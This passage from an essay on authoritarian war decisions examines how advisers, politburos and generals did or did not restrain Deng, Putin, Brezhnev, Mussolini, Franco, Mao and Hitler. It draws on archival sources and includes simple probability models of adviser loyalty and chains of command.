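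Historians have also suggested that Deng wanted the war for domestic reasons. Xiaoming Zhang, in *Deng Xiaoping's Long War*, emphasises that Deng wanted to expose the army's weaknesses so that he could reform it. Jost replies that the main evidence is a speech Deng gave late in the fighting, which reads like a justification after the fact. Another view, associated with Joseph Torigian, is that Deng was showing his power by forcing an unpopular war on a reluctant bureaucracy. Jost objects that Deng was closely involved in the planning, so a failure would have damaged him badly. That is a fair objection if Deng expected to fail, but he could have wanted to show his authority and also expected to win. If showing his authority was his main aim, a better forecast might still have stopped him, but only if it led him to think the war would make him look weak.

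In the 1980s China's leaders moved to a siloed system. Jost believes Xi Jinping inherited it, though he warns that outsiders know little about how Xi makes decisions. The armed forces report to Xi through the Central Military Commission, and civilian agencies have little opportunity to check these reports.

### When the officials are wrong too

Mastro accepts much of Jost's argument but questions how much institutions can achieve. Jost's case studies try to show that officials already had the information that would have prevented the mistake, but she objects that this treats the information as clearer than it was. Officials also work with incomplete evidence, and agencies, or people within one agency, interpret it differently. A historian who knows how a war ended can easily pick out the official who was right and forget the others who were just as confident but wrong.

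Germany's experience in 1941 supports her argument. The staff officers who underestimated the Red Army believed their own figures, so freer discussion among them might not have corrected the mistake. Jost would presumably reply that an integrated system adds people with different outlooks, such as diplomats, not just more officers.

Mastro also argues that leaders can misinterpret accurate reports. The political scientist Robert Jervis observed in 1968 that leaders tend to fit new information into what they already believe. Mastro cites Keren Yarhi-Milo's finding that leaders judge an adversary's intentions largely from vivid personal impressions, while intelligence agencies concentrate on the indicators they know best, usually military capabilities. Leaders and agencies can therefore reach different conclusions from the same evidence, even when no one is lying or afraid. In a crisis, a leader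 also has to decide quickly, and Jost's theory does not specify how much information is enough.

### Why an insecure ruler prefers a less able adviser

A ruler also chooses who advises him. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explain why a rational dictator might choose a mediocre adviser, or vizier. A vizier can betray the ruler to a plotter, and a competent one is better at telling which plotters are likely to succeed.

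A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a plotter approaches the adviser. There is a 30 percent chance that the plotter is strong, in which case a coup will succeed with the adviser's help. Otherwise it will fail. The adviser gains 10 from a successful coup, loses 10 from a failed one, and neither gains nor loses by staying loyal. If he cannot tell strong plotters from weak ones, he would lose 4 on average by joining the plot, so he refuses.

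Now suppose he judges plotters correctly 80 percent of the time. Out of 100 plotters, 30 are strong, and he recognises 24 of them. He also mistakes 14 of the 70 weak ones for strong. When he thinks a plotter is strong, he is therefore right 24 times out of 38, or 63 percent. Joining such a plotter gains him about 2.6 on average, so he betrays the ruler.

An adviser who is right only 60 percent of the time recognises 18 strong plotters and mistakes 28 weak ones for strong. Even when a plotter looks strong to him, the coup will probably fail, so he stays loyal. He is no more honest than his abler colleague and wants the same things, but he does not trust his own judgment enough to risk his life.

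With these payoffs, the tipping point is an accuracy of 70 percent, which is one minus the chance that the plotter is strong. Rulers who are more likely to face a strong plotter can therefore safely employ only less accurate advisers. A secure ruler, for whom that chance is only 10 percent, can safely employ an adviser who is right up to 90 percent of the time. If the chance rises to 40 percent, the limit falls to 60 percent.

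Paying the adviser more does not fully solve the problem. Egorov and Sonin point out that a dictator can deliver rewards and punishments only if he survives. His promises are therefore least credible when a coup is most likely to succeed, which is when he needs them.

Applying the model to war assumes that people who are good at judging plotters are also good at judging foreign armies. That is plausible for a security chief but less so for a logistics expert, whom even a nervous ruler might safely keep. In *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships*, Alexei Zakharov (2016) gives a reason capable officials may be less loyal that does not depend on this assumption. The next ruler will also want them, so they have less to lose if the present one falls. Jost added in the ChinaTalk interview that ability also affects candour. An expert who contradicts the ruler can point to experience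 and a record, while someone chosen only for loyalty can rely only on the ruler's trust.

### Russia in February 2022

Vladimir Putin planned the full-scale invasion of Ukraine with very few people. In a Royal United Services Institute study, *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues (2022) found that even deputy heads of branches in the Russian General Staff learned of the intention to invade and occupy Ukraine only days beforehand. Tactical units received their orders only hours before. The Financial Times reported in February 2023 that Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, learned of the invasion by telephone at about 1 a.m. on 24 February 2022, the day it began.

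People who did not know of Putin's plan to invade Ukraine could not warn him about it. When the war started, Russia still held roughly $300 billion of its central bank reserves where Western governments could freeze them. One explanation is that Putin had not asked his financial officials to prepare for an invasion, although he may also have doubted that the West would freeze the reserves.

The planners planned to take control of Ukraine within ten days, according to Zabrodskyi and colleagues. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, which also ran operations in Ukraine, had been confident that the government in Kyiv would fall. But in one of the polls carried out for the FSB, 84 percent of Ukrainians said they would regard Russian forces as occupiers, and 2 percent as liberators. It is unclear whether anyone showed Putin those results.

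Accurate warnings were also available in public. On 3 February 2022 Mikhail Khodarenok, a retired colonel who had served in the General Staff, wrote in a Moscow military newspaper that Ukrainians would not welcome a Russian army and that Russia would not win quickly. The American government had also warned Putin, as Carter had warned Deng. In November 2021 William Burns, the director of the CIA, travelled to Moscow and told Putin by telephone that an invasion would have serious consequences.

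Fear of Putin is the usual explanation for the Russian services' bad forecasts, but it cannot be the whole one, because American officials, who had no reason to fear him, also expected Kyiv to fall within days. Some of what the Russian services got wrong was hard to get right, which is Mastro's point again. At the end of March 2022 the White House did say that Putin's advisers were too afraid to tell him the truth about how the war was going. However, it was a hostile government speaking in wartime, it did not publish its evidence, and its statement concerned reports made after the invasion, not the forecasts before it.

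The best-known evidence of fear is the Security Council meeting that Russian state television broadcast on 21 February. Putin sat alone at a desk and called on senior officials one by one to say whether Russia should recognise the independence of two separatist regions in eastern Ukraine. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, suggested giving the West a last chance to make Kyiv accept a settlement. Putin pressed him to speak plainly. Naryshkin stumbled, then said he supported making the regions part of Russia. Putin told him they were not discussing that.

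The broadcast shows the head of an intelligence agency visibly unsure what Putin wanted to hear, and Putin willing to humiliate him in front of the country. It also shows that senior officials would publicly endorse a decision of this kind. But Putin asked them only about recognition, and some may not have known that an invasion was coming, so the broadcast does not show that they endorsed it. Nor does it reveal what they had told him in private or in writing. Putin said during the meeting that he had not discussed the question with them in advance. If that was true, he had made up his mind without them; otherwise the meeting was staged. Watches visible in the footage suggested that officials had recorded it hours before television presented it as live.

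Better information might not have stopped Putin. Reuters reported in September 2022 that Dmitry Kozak, his envoy on Ukraine, had told him as the war began that Kyiv had provisionally agreed to stay out of NATO. By this account, Putin rejected the deal because he now wanted territory as well. The Kremlin denied the story. Kozak could offer advice, but Putin did not need the consent of Kozak or anyone else on Russia's Security Council to invade.

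## Cabinets and politburos: when ministers have to agree

A ruler can ignore his ministers' advice unless he needs their agreement to act. Few dictatorships give ministers a formal veto over war. The actual influence of a cabinet or politburo depends on who its members are, what they know and how the ruler consults them.

A ruler risks more by dismissing a minister who runs an army, a secret police force or a regional party organisation than by dismissing one who owes him his post entirely. To restrain the ruler, members of a cabinet or politburo also need to see the papers he sees. A norm of shared responsibility helps too, under which every member must defend the body's decisions in public and can expect to be consulted beforehand.

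The ruler may also want his colleagues' agreement to protect himself. If they voted for a war, they will find it harder to remove him for losing it. This gives them leverage if he asks before he acts, because they can refuse to share the blame. If he collects their signatures afterwards, he spreads the blame just as well without giving them a say in the decision.

How a ruler consults his ministers can decide the outcome even when nobody's opinion changes. Suppose six of ten ministers oppose an invasion, and the ruler could survive dismissing two of them but not all six. If the ten meet, the six discover that they are a majority, and the ruler has to give way. If he sees them one at a time and tells each that the others have agreed, each of the six thinks he would be objecting alone and gives in.

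### The Politburo declines to send troops, March 1979

In mid-March 1979, soldiers in the western Afghan city of Herat joined an uprising against the communist government of Nur Mohammad Taraki. Taraki asked Moscow for troops, and the Soviet Politburo discussed the crisis for three days. The minutes are available as the Wilson Center's *Transcript of CPSU CC Politburo Discussions on Afghanistan* (1979).

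Brezhnev was away on Saturday 17 March, so Andrei Kirilenko, a senior party secretary, chaired the meeting. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, said that the Soviet Union must under no circumstances lose Afghanistan. Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister, had already prepared two plans for sending troops. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, accepted that the world would call the Soviets aggressors. Kirilenko and the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, asked who the troops would be fighting, and Kirilenko feared that many would be ordinary Afghans. The members still agreed to put two divisions on the border, and Kirilenko said the next day that they had been inclined to send some troops into Afghanistan.

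Kosygin then telephoned Taraki and asked why a government with an army of 100,000 men could not save one city. Taraki answered that hardly anyone supported the government. Kosygin told his colleagues that Taraki had said this almost without realising it. Taraki wanted Soviet Tajiks in Afghan uniforms to crew his tanks, but Kosygin told him that the press would expose this immediately.

By Sunday opinion had reversed. Andropov said he had thought it over and concluded that only Soviet troops could decide the outcome, and that using them was "entirely inadmissible". Gromyko now listed the harm an invasion would do, including damage to détente and arms control and the loss of a planned summit between Brezhnev and President Carter. Ustinov agreed to rule out sending troops. Brezhnev joined the meeting on Monday and endorsed the decision. Afghan forces put down the mutiny without Soviet ground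 troops, and on 12 April the Politburo accepted an eleven-page report that firmly opposed using them, according to Gregory's *Lenin's Brain*.

The members had listened to one another's doubts, obtained new information and changed their minds within a day. But the episode doesn't meet the first test of a constraint on the ruler, because nothing in the minutes shows that Brezhnev wanted to send troops. He may even have caused the reversal. On Saturday Kosygin had said he would need Brezhnev's approval before calling Taraki. Ustinov said he had consulted Brezhnev before speaking to Taraki's deputy, Hafizullah Amin, on Sunday morning. If Brezhnev told either of them that he opposed sending troops, the others may have been following his lead.

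### A small group decides to invade, December 1979

Amin overthrew Taraki in September and had him killed in October. Brezhnev had received Taraki in Moscow just before the coup and promised him support. Brezhnev's doctor, Yevgeny Chazov, remembered him asking whether other countries would still believe his word. *Inside the Soviet Invasion of Afghanistan and the Seizure of Kabul* (Lyakhovskiy 2007) treats that remark as a key to the decision to invade.

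The KGB also suspected Amin of turning towards the United States. On 27 October he spent forty minutes alone with the acting American chargé d'affaires. The National Security Archive (2019), a research group at George Washington University, says that this meeting and Taraki's murder caused alarm in Moscow.

A commission of Andropov, Gromyko, Ustinov and Boris Ponomarev, who headed the party's International Department, handled Afghan policy. At the end of October they still recommended working with Amin while hiding their distrust of him and limiting arms deliveries. In early December Andropov wrote to Brezhnev proposing Soviet help for a plot by Afghan exiles to replace Amin. He thought the Soviet forces already in Afghanistan would be enough, with more near the border as a precaution.

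On 8 December Andropov, Ustinov, Gromyko and the party's chief ideologist, Mikhail Suslov, met in Brezhnev's office. Andropov and Ustinov warned that American missiles in Afghanistan could threaten targets such as the Baikonur space centre. The group decided to prepare two options for removing Amin, one using the KGB and the other sending in Soviet troops.

The distribution lists for two Politburo decisions show how much the group of officials involved had shrunk. Eleven named officials, including Kosygin, received the decision of 18 March, according to the Wilson Center's *CPSU CC Politburo Decisions on Afghanistan* (1979). When the Politburo approved a special detachment for Kabul on 6 December, the extract went to five: Brezhnev, Andropov, Gromyko, Suslov and Ustinov.

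| | March 1979 | December 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| **Membership** | Most of the leadership, including Kosygin | Brezhnev and a few colleagues, with other members adding signatures |
| **Procedure** | Three days of recorded discussion | Private meetings, a one-page resolution and spoken orders |
| **Information** | Embassy cables, military and KGB reports, and calls to both Afghan leaders | Andropov's letter and KGB reports, with dissenting officials pushed aside |

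Several people who knew Afghanistan well had lost their influence by December. General Ivan Pavlovsky, who had spent two months there, reported that the Afghan army was stable and could, with suitable work, deal with the rebels. Ustinov told him he had analysed nothing and stopped calling him in. Alexander Puzanov, the ambassador for seven years, came home in November, and no Soviet leader asked for his opinion. Boris Ivanov, the KGB's senior man in Kabul, was the only senior Soviet official there to keep his post throughout. The National Security Archive suggests this may have been because he favoured intervention.

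Nikolai Ogarkov, the Chief of the General Staff, did object. On 10 December Ustinov told him to prepare 75,000 to 80,000 men. Ogarkov called the plan reckless and said a force of that size could not stabilise the country. Ustinov replied, "Are you going to teach the Politburo?" Ogarkov then argued before Brezhnev's small group that the invasion would turn the Islamic world against the Soviet Union. Andropov told him to stick to military affairs, and Brezhnev sided with Andropov. Ogarkov and two senior colleagues, Sergei Akhromeyev and Valentin Varennikov, later put their objections in writing, but Ustinov told them the decision had already been made.

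Much of the evidence for these objections comes from Varennikov, who was not in Brezhnev's office and recalled the events years later. The date of the confrontation in that office is also uncertain. The Wilson Center's *Summary of a meeting on Afghanistan* (1979) and Lyakhovskiy's earlier book, *The Tragedy and Valor of Afghan* (1995), put it on 10 December, but his 2007 account puts it on the 11th. Lyakhovskiy had been Varennikov's assistant in Afghanistan, so he was not an outside observer. Ogarkov did not oppose every Soviet deployment. On 4 December he and Andropov had jointly proposed sending the special detachment, about 500 military intelligence troops in uniforms that would hide their origin.

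On 12 December Konstantin Chernenko, a party secretary close to Brezhnev, wrote out the resolution by hand. The text, in the Bukovsky Archive's *Situation in "A"* (2016), approves unspecified "measures" put forward by Andropov, Ustinov and Gromyko and entrusts the three men with carrying them out. It mentions neither Afghanistan nor troops. Ten Politburo members signed as present. Three who had been absent signed on 25 and 26 December, when the invasion was under way or about to begin.

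The full Politburo may never have met. Lyakhovskiy cites evidence that the small group decided and then asked the others to sign. Ponomarev, whom the resolution lists as present, later said that nobody had asked his advice. Lyakhovskiy also suggests that the resolution may originally have covered only an operation against Amin by forces already in the country, and that the leaders added the invasion later, orally. Its wording is vague enough to fit either.

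Kosygin's signature is missing. Gromyko's deputy, Georgy Kornienko, said Kosygin was ill in hospital, but Lyakhovskiy reports that Kosygin telephoned Ogarkov on 11 December and asked him to change Ustinov's mind.

A full debate would have given opponents a chance to find one another, but it might not have stopped the invasion. Andropov, Gromyko and Ustinov had rejected sending troops in March, but all three now wanted to send them. They ran the KGB, the foreign ministry and the armed forces, so their colleagues depended on them for information. The diplomatic risks also looked different. Brezhnev and Carter had held their summit in June and signed the SALT II arms treaty, though the US Senate had not ratified it. On the day of the resolution, NATO approved new American missiles for Western Europe. Secrecy may also explain why the group was kept small, since the plan required deceiving an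 allied leader before removing him.

Brezhnev's regime was one of Weeks's "machines", but the insiders best placed to punish him for a failed war were the ones proposing it. The General Staff's objections fail the second test because they did not stop the invasion or, as far as the evidence shows, change it in any important way.

### Italy stays out in 1939 and goes in in 1940

Mussolini's formal power was limited, since the constitution gave King Victor Emmanuel III the right to declare war, and the king could dismiss a prime minister. But Mussolini could dismiss most ministers at will, and he ran the war, navy, air and interior ministries himself.

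In May 1939 Mussolini signed a treaty promising to fight alongside Germany. As Hitler prepared to attack Poland that August, several people around him tried to keep Italy out. Galeazzo Ciano, the foreign minister and Mussolini's son-in-law, told the German finance minister that Britain and France would fight and that the Axis was not ready for a war of attrition, according to ibiblio's *Analytical List of Documents*. Ciano's diary shows Mussolini changing his mind repeatedly, one day accepting that Italy was too weak and the next insisting that honour required him to march with Hitler.

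On 25 August Mussolini wrote to Hitler that Italy could join at once only if Germany supplied the arms and raw materials it needed. The next day he met his ministers and service chiefs to draw up a list, which included 6 million tons of coal, 7 million tons of oil and 1 million tons of timber. Ciano wrote in his diary that the list would kill a bull if a bull could read. Bernardo Attolico, the ambassador in Berlin, made the demands even harder to meet by telling the Germans that everything had to arrive before Italy could fight. Hitler replied that he could not meet them, and on 1 September Italy declared itself a "non-belligerent".

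The amounts on the list were meant to be impossible to supply, yet they were smaller than what Italy would have needed. Carlo Favagrossa, the general who took charge of war production that September, later published figures showing that Italy would have to import about 14 million tons of coal and more than 8 million tons of oil for a year of war.

Italy in 1939 meets the first two tests reasonably well, since Mussolini wanted to fight on at least some days that August and stayed out. The third is harder to meet. Ciano's diary is evidence from the time that he and others pressed Mussolini to stay out, but Mussolini already knew that Italy was weak, and earlier that year he had told Hitler in a memorandum that it would not be ready before 1943. His advisers probably made the difference between a reluctant dictator and a committed one, and gave him a way to break his promise without admitting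 it. In the autumn he dismissed several strongly pro-Axis officials, and Time magazine described the ministers who remained, Mussolini among them, as "the neutrality bloc".

By late May 1940 Germany had overrun the Netherlands and Belgium and was defeating France. Pietro Badoglio, the chief of the armed forces' general staff, says he repeated his warnings when he and Italo Balbo, the governor of Libya, saw Mussolini on 26 May. In his memoir, *Italy in the Second World War* (Badoglio 1948), he recalls saying that war would be suicide and that Italy had about twenty divisions with 70 percent of their equipment, another twenty with half, and not even enough shirts for the army. By his account, Mussolini answered that the war would be over by September, and that he needed a few thousand dead to attend the peace conference as a belligerent.

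The objection that had worked in 1939 depended on the war being long. By Favagrossa's account, the army had enough ammunition on 1 June 1940 for little more than a month of battle. That would be a disaster if the war lasted for years, but it seemed tolerable if France was about to surrender and Britain would soon make peace. Badoglio could not use Italy's weakness to show that Mussolini was wrong about how soon the war would end.

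Mussolini also gave his opponents no chance to unite. According to Badoglio, neither the cabinet nor the Fascist Grand Council, which would turn against Mussolini in July 1943, met to consider the decision to enter the war. Mussolini offered Hitler a date before announcing it to the service chiefs on 29 May. The king, who had favoured staying out in 1939, gave way. Badoglio considered resigning but stayed, reasoning that his departure would change nothing and that he could at least prevent some of Mussolini's mistakes.

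Badoglio had a strong motive to make his opposition sound forceful, since he had remained in command when Italy went to war. Balbo, the only other witness Badoglio names to the conversation on 26 May, died in an air crash a month later. The meeting of 29 May is better documented because someone took down Mussolini's speech in shorthand. Each German victory had weakened the case for waiting, and Mussolini told the service chiefs that he had moved Italy's planned entry forward twice, from the spring of 1941 to September 1940 after Germany's success in Norway and Denmark, and then to any day after 5 June.

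*Mussolini unleashed, 1939-1941* (Knox, 1982) emphasises the limits of Mussolini's power, and Italy's nine months of non-belligerency fit that view. But most of the people who could have restrained him relied on the same argument about a long war. Once he stopped believing it, and the king would not use his own authority, Mussolini no longer needed anyone's agreement, and Italy declared war on 10 June 1940.

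### Did Franco's officials keep Spain out?

Francisco Franco, Spain's dictator, came close to following him. On 14 June 1940 Spanish troops occupied the international city of Tangier, and a few days later Franco's government offered to enter the war in return for supplies, French Morocco, part of Algeria and other African territory. Germany did not accept at once. By the time Hitler wanted Spanish help to capture Gibraltar, Britain had not surrendered and Franco had reason to expect a longer war.

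Spain was in no condition to fight a war in 1940. The civil war had ended the year before, people were going hungry, and the country needed imported grain and oil that the British navy could stop. Ministers and generals disagreed about what to do. Ramón Serrano Suñer, Franco's brother-in-law, favoured the Axis, while the foreign minister, Juan Beigbeder, had moved towards the British. In October Franco replaced Beigbeder with Serrano Suñer, so he still had a choice despite the split in the cabinet.

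Hitler and Franco met at Hendaye, on the French border, on 23 October. Hitler would not promise French Morocco to Spain, partly because this might drive France's African colonies over to the Free French. Spain signed a secret protocol agreeing to enter the war at a date still to be settled. In November Luis Carrero Blanco, the naval staff's head of operations, advised that Spain should not fight until the Axis had taken the Suez Canal, because until then Britain could still use its sea power against Spain's trade and islands. On 7 December Admiral Wilhelm Canaris, the head of German military intelligence, asked Franco to let German troops enter Spain on 10 January. Franco refused, citing food shortages and the danger from the British navy.

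Britain was also paying Spanish generals to argue for neutrality. In 1940 it set aside $10 million for them in a New York account, through the financier Juan March. The British officials who ran the scheme thought it valuable, but they had an interest in its success, and some of the generals may have taken money for saying what they already believed.

Paul Preston argues in his 1993 biography of Franco that Franco was eager to join the Axis in 1940 and stayed out because Hitler would not meet his demands. Franco's defenders have long claimed that he wanted to stay out and made extravagant demands in order to be refused, much as the Italians had done in August 1939. His offer in June to enter the war counts heavily against this claim, because he had no need to volunteer if he was looking for an excuse to stay out.

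Spain therefore passes the first test for the summer of 1940, but less clearly for December. It did stay out, so something stopped Franco or changed his mind. The case for his officials is weaker on the third test. Carrero Blanco's advice is in a dated document, and it matches one of the reasons Franco gave Canaris a few weeks later. But hunger, British sea power and Hitler's refusal to promise Morocco were also reasons to stay out, and Franco could see them without his naval staff. If Hitler had offered Morocco and enough grain in the summer, it would have been a much harder test of the influence of the naval staff and the paid generals.

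### Mao's colleagues and the Korean War

China's leaders met in October 1950 to debate whether to enter the Korean War. American and other United Nations forces had defeated North Korea's invasion of the South and were preparing to advance north. On 1 October Stalin urged Mao to send troops. Many of the Chinese leaders doubted that China should fight. The country had just emerged from a civil war, its economy was weak, and it had little defence against American air power.

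The documents show how unsettled the decision was. Mao's published works include a telegram to Stalin, dated 2 October, which says that China will send troops. But the message that the Soviet ambassador forwarded to Moscow on 3 October was a refusal, at least for the time being. In it Mao said that many comrades in the party's Central Committee thought caution was necessary. The Chinese historian Shen Zhihua has argued that Mao drafted the first telegram but did not send it, because his colleagues disagreed.

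The Politburo held an enlarged meeting on 4 and 5 October. Mao asked the participants to set out the disadvantages of intervening, and they raised many. Lin Biao, one of the most successful commanders of the civil war, was among the doubters and had declined to lead the force, pleading illness. Mao replied that their reasons were sound, but that it would be painful to stand by while a neighbour was in danger. Peng Dehuai, another leading general, arrived partway through the meeting. On the second day he spoke in favour of fighting, and the leadership decided to intervene.

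Zhou Enlai, the prime minister, travelled to see Stalin and learned that Soviet aircraft would not immediately cover Chinese troops in Korea, which gave Mao reason to hesitate. On 12 October Mao suspended the operation, but the next day he and his colleagues in Beijing confirmed that China would fight anyway.

Mao's colleagues had much of what allows a collective body to restrain a leader. Several had led armies, they knew the main arguments against the war, and Mao wanted their support before taking such a risk. Yet they fail the second test, though they may have caused a delay of a few days. Mao appears to have wanted to intervene, and he did. Even the refusal of 3 October may not show their influence, since citing cautious comrades was a useful way to bargain with Stalin for more help. The later pause resulted from Stalin's position on air cover rather than renewed opposition in the Politburo.

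Accounts of the debate rely heavily on memoirs and official histories written after China had fought the United States to a stalemate, an outcome that made Mao's judgement look better and his colleagues' doubts look timid. The message of 3 October was written before China intervened, so it is free of that hindsight. Chinese troops began crossing the Yalu River into Korea in force on 19 October, under Peng's command.

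## Delay and refusal by commanders

After a ruler decides on war, officers still have to carry out the decision. Ogarkov argued against invading Afghanistan but then organised the deployment as ordered. Other commanders have kept resisting after the decision, sometimes so quietly that the ruler may not have noticed.

### From questions to open refusal

Most research on military disobedience looks at groups, but whether an order is carried out can depend on a single officer. *Rogues, degenerates, and heroes* (Hundman and Parkinson, 2019) therefore examines when individual officers disobey. Eric Hundman has sorted their disobedience into four types, summarised by The World (2022): defying an order, refining it, obeying it grudgingly and leaving the armed forces. The table below divides resistance into finer categories, ordered from least to most open.

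| Form | What the officer does | What it usually costs him |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for clarification | Asks what the order means, or wants it in writing | Little, unless his superiors are looking for disloyalty |
| Finding technical obstacles | Reports that the troops, supplies or weather are not good enough | His credibility, if the ruler checks or the obstacle disappears |
| Postponing | Accepts the aim and asks for a later date | The ruler's favour, and perhaps his post if a rival promises to act sooner |
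| Partial compliance | Carries out the mildest version he can defend | Nothing if nobody notices, and a charge of disobedience if somebody does |
| Resigning | Gives up his post | His career and any influence over what happens next |
| Refusing openly | Tells his superiors he will not do it | His command, often his freedom and sometimes his life |

The quieter forms of resistance carry little risk for a commander because they look like ordinary staff work. They are also weak for that reason, since a general who says he cannot attack without more ammunition has more or less promised to attack once it arrives. A general who says the attack is wrong avoids that commitment, but he has told the ruler that he is an opponent.

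Resignation works only if other people hear about it and care. Ludwig Beck, Halder's predecessor as chief of the Army General Staff, resigned in 1938 over Hitler's plans to attack Czechoslovakia. His departure had no effect even as a protest, according to Sendtner's study of the German military opposition, *Die deutsche Militäropposition im ersten Kriegsjahr* (1955), and the regime later forbade officers to resign on their own initiative. Some officers would also think it improper to resign in protest. In the American debate, described in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs (2020), the historian Richard Kohn argues that even hinting at it would be wrong. The norm that protects elected leaders from their generals in a democracy also protects a dictator.

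### Ten officers and one order

If ten officers must each pass on an order, and each independently does so with probability 0.95, the order reaches the troops with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60. With twenty officers, the probability is about 0.36. But if they all do whatever one superior does, and he complies with probability 0.95, the order gets through with probability 0.95 however many officers there are.

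Each officer is equally willing to obey in both cases, but the order has ten separate chances to fail when the officers make up their own minds and only one when they copy their superior. A long chain of command therefore restrains a ruler only to the extent that the people in it judge for themselves. Real officers fall somewhere in between, since they share training and loyalties and watch one another for signs of hesitation. If identical machines replaced them, the order would have little more than one chance to fail.

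A ruler can also replace an officer who refuses. If each of the ten independent officers has a deputy who is just as likely to comply, an officer and his deputy block the order only when both refuse, which happens once in 400 times. The order then gets through all ten positions with probability 0.9975^10, or about 0.975.

Having commanders decide independently stops helping the resisters when the ruler has ten units and needs only one of them. If each commander has a 5% chance of refusing and they decide separately, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion. If they all follow a senior general who has the same 5% chance of refusing, it is one in twenty. An officer whose signature the ruler needs may be able to stop an order alone, but officers who command interchangeable units have to refuse together.

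### Hitler's western offensive, autumn 1939

On 27 September 1939, the day Warsaw surrendered, Hitler told Brauchitsch and Halder that he would attack in the west, through the neutral Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Three days later Halder offered to resign. Brauchitsch would not let him, and the two agreed to oppose the plan and, if necessary, resign together.

Nearly every senior commander shared their view. *Die deutsche Opposition gegen Hitler zwischen Polen- und Frankreichfeldzug* (Kosthorst, 1954) reconstructs their reports from Halder's diary. Fedor von Bock, who had led an army group in Poland, said that the infantry was much worse than that of 1914, and that so many officers had died because attacks depended on them leading from the front. Wilhelm von Leeb, who commanded in the west, reported that some of his reserve divisions could hold a trench line only if the front was quiet.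 Many generals also feared that an assault on the French fortifications would turn into another Verdun. Gerd von Rundstedt wrote to Brauchitsch on 31 October that the planned operation could not have "any decisive effect on the war".

Even men close to Hitler had doubts. Walther von Reichenau, one of the generals friendliest to the regime, proposed to Hitler on 25 October that he postpone the attack. Wilhelm Keitel, the head of the armed forces high command, was so submissive that army officers called him a lackey. Yet he later testified that he too had opposed a winter campaign, because the days were short and a political settlement still seemed possible. He also testified, according to the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT*, the record of the main Nuremberg trial, that Hitler accused him of conspiring with the generals and then refused to let him resign. Keitel was on trial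 for planning aggressive war, so he had strong reason to stress his opposition. But the letters and diaries of 1939 clearly show that the army leadership as a whole opposed the attack.

Hitler provisionally chose 12 November for the attack. The army had asked for seven days' warning, so he had to confirm the date by 5 November. Meanwhile Halder told Helmuth Groscurth, a liaison officer from military intelligence, to plan a coup. One of Halder's deputies, Carl-Heinrich von Stülpnagel, toured the front to find out which commanders would support it. In his diary on 3 November, quoted in *Germans invade the Low Countries*, Halder wrote that none of the higher headquarters thought the offensive had "any prospect of success". The next day he had the preparations for an abandoned coup of September 1938 updated.

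On 5 November Brauchitsch took a memorandum to Hitler and tried to talk him out of the attack on technical grounds. According to World War Two Daily's *Sunday 5 November 1939* (2016), he said that the infantry had lacked fighting spirit in Poland, that there had been mutinies against officers, and that the army needed more training. These arguments were poorly chosen, because Hitler could ask for proof and they reflected badly on Brauchitsch's own command. Hitler broke off the conversation and threatened to stamp out the "spirit of Zossen", after the town south of Berlin where the army had its headquarters. Matthews (2014) describes Brauchitsch coming back grey-faced, with trembling hands. Hitler confirmed the attack for 12 November.

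Halder feared that the remark about Zossen meant Hitler had discovered the plot, although Hitler was probably complaining only about the army's pessimism. Halder ordered the incriminating papers destroyed and sent Groscurth to discuss an assassination with Canaris, who refused to be involved. On 10 November Leeb met Bock and Rundstedt, the other two army group commanders in the west. All three thought the offensive was a mistake, but Bock and Rundstedt would not take political action to prevent it. Brauchitsch rejected active resistance again on 27 November, and in early January Halder told Beck that the conditions for a coup did not exist.

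Most of the people through whom the order had to pass opposed it, but they did not act independently. Halder had no authority to command troops and, as Sendtner notes, could not have moved a single company on his own. He needed Brauchitsch, and most of the field commanders were waiting for one of the two men to act. Once Brauchitsch gave in, the army went on preparing for an attack that hardly any of its leaders wanted.

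### The weather and the generals

On 7 November Hitler postponed the 12 November attack by three days, and he kept postponing it until the following spring. Heavy rain had set in on the western front, and Hermann Göring had reported that the air force could not fly, which would have left the tanks without close support from bombers.

Keitel and his chief of operations, Alfred Jodl, signed the orders that passed on these decisions (Keitel 1939). They issued eleven postponements between 7 November and 13 January. They cited the weather in seven of them, and also the state of the railways in the one issued on 7 November. They gave no reason in the other four, all issued from 27 November to 12 December.

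Kosthorst concluded that only the weather had any visible effect on Hitler. *Den tyska krigsledningen 1939–1942*, a 1946 article in Svensk Tidskrift, instead says the generals won a tug-of-war and made good use of the time. Hitler could have used the weather as an excuse to give way without admitting it, and the postponement orders that gave no reason leave some room for that reading. The king of Belgium and the queen of the Netherlands also offered to mediate on 7 November, which may have influenced the first postponement.

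But Hitler acted as though he meant to attack. On 5 November he heard the army's case against the offensive from its commander-in-chief and ordered it anyway. For the next five weeks he reviewed the date every few days, which kept the army ready to move. On 23 November he assembled the senior commanders and denounced those who had opposed him. On 10 January he set the offensive for 17 January, provided the forecast was good enough, and three days later he called it off because of the weather.

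The army's requirement of a week's notice may have made delays from bad weather more likely, though there is no sign that the planners set it for that purpose. Hitler had to choose a date from a long-range forecast, which in 1939 was little better than a guess. The timetable of late November reduced the notice to five days. By 7 May 1940 Hitler was planning to give the order at noon on the day before the attack, which began on 10 May.

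Hitler wanted to attack in November and did not, so the offensive passes the first two tests for a constraint. It largely fails the third, because the rain explains the postponements better than the generals' objections do, even though those objections are unusually well documented.

### What the delay did for the final plan

Kosthorst thinks an attack in November would very probably have failed. The German army was much better trained and equipped six months later, and it had a better plan.

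*The Planning and Conduct of the German Campaign*, a chapter of the British official history based on German documents from the time, traces the plan through five versions. The first, of 19 October, aimed mainly to win ground in Belgium and northern France for the air and sea war against Britain. The second, of 29 October, followed Hitler's wishes and called for a frontal attack on either side of the Belgian city of Liège. Rundstedt objected that this would only push the Allied armies back to the river Somme. He and his chief of staff, Manstein, wanted the main blow to fall further south, to cut those armies off. Hitler had been considering an attack through Sedan, on the southern part of the front, but only as a secondary thrust that he might reinforce if it went well.

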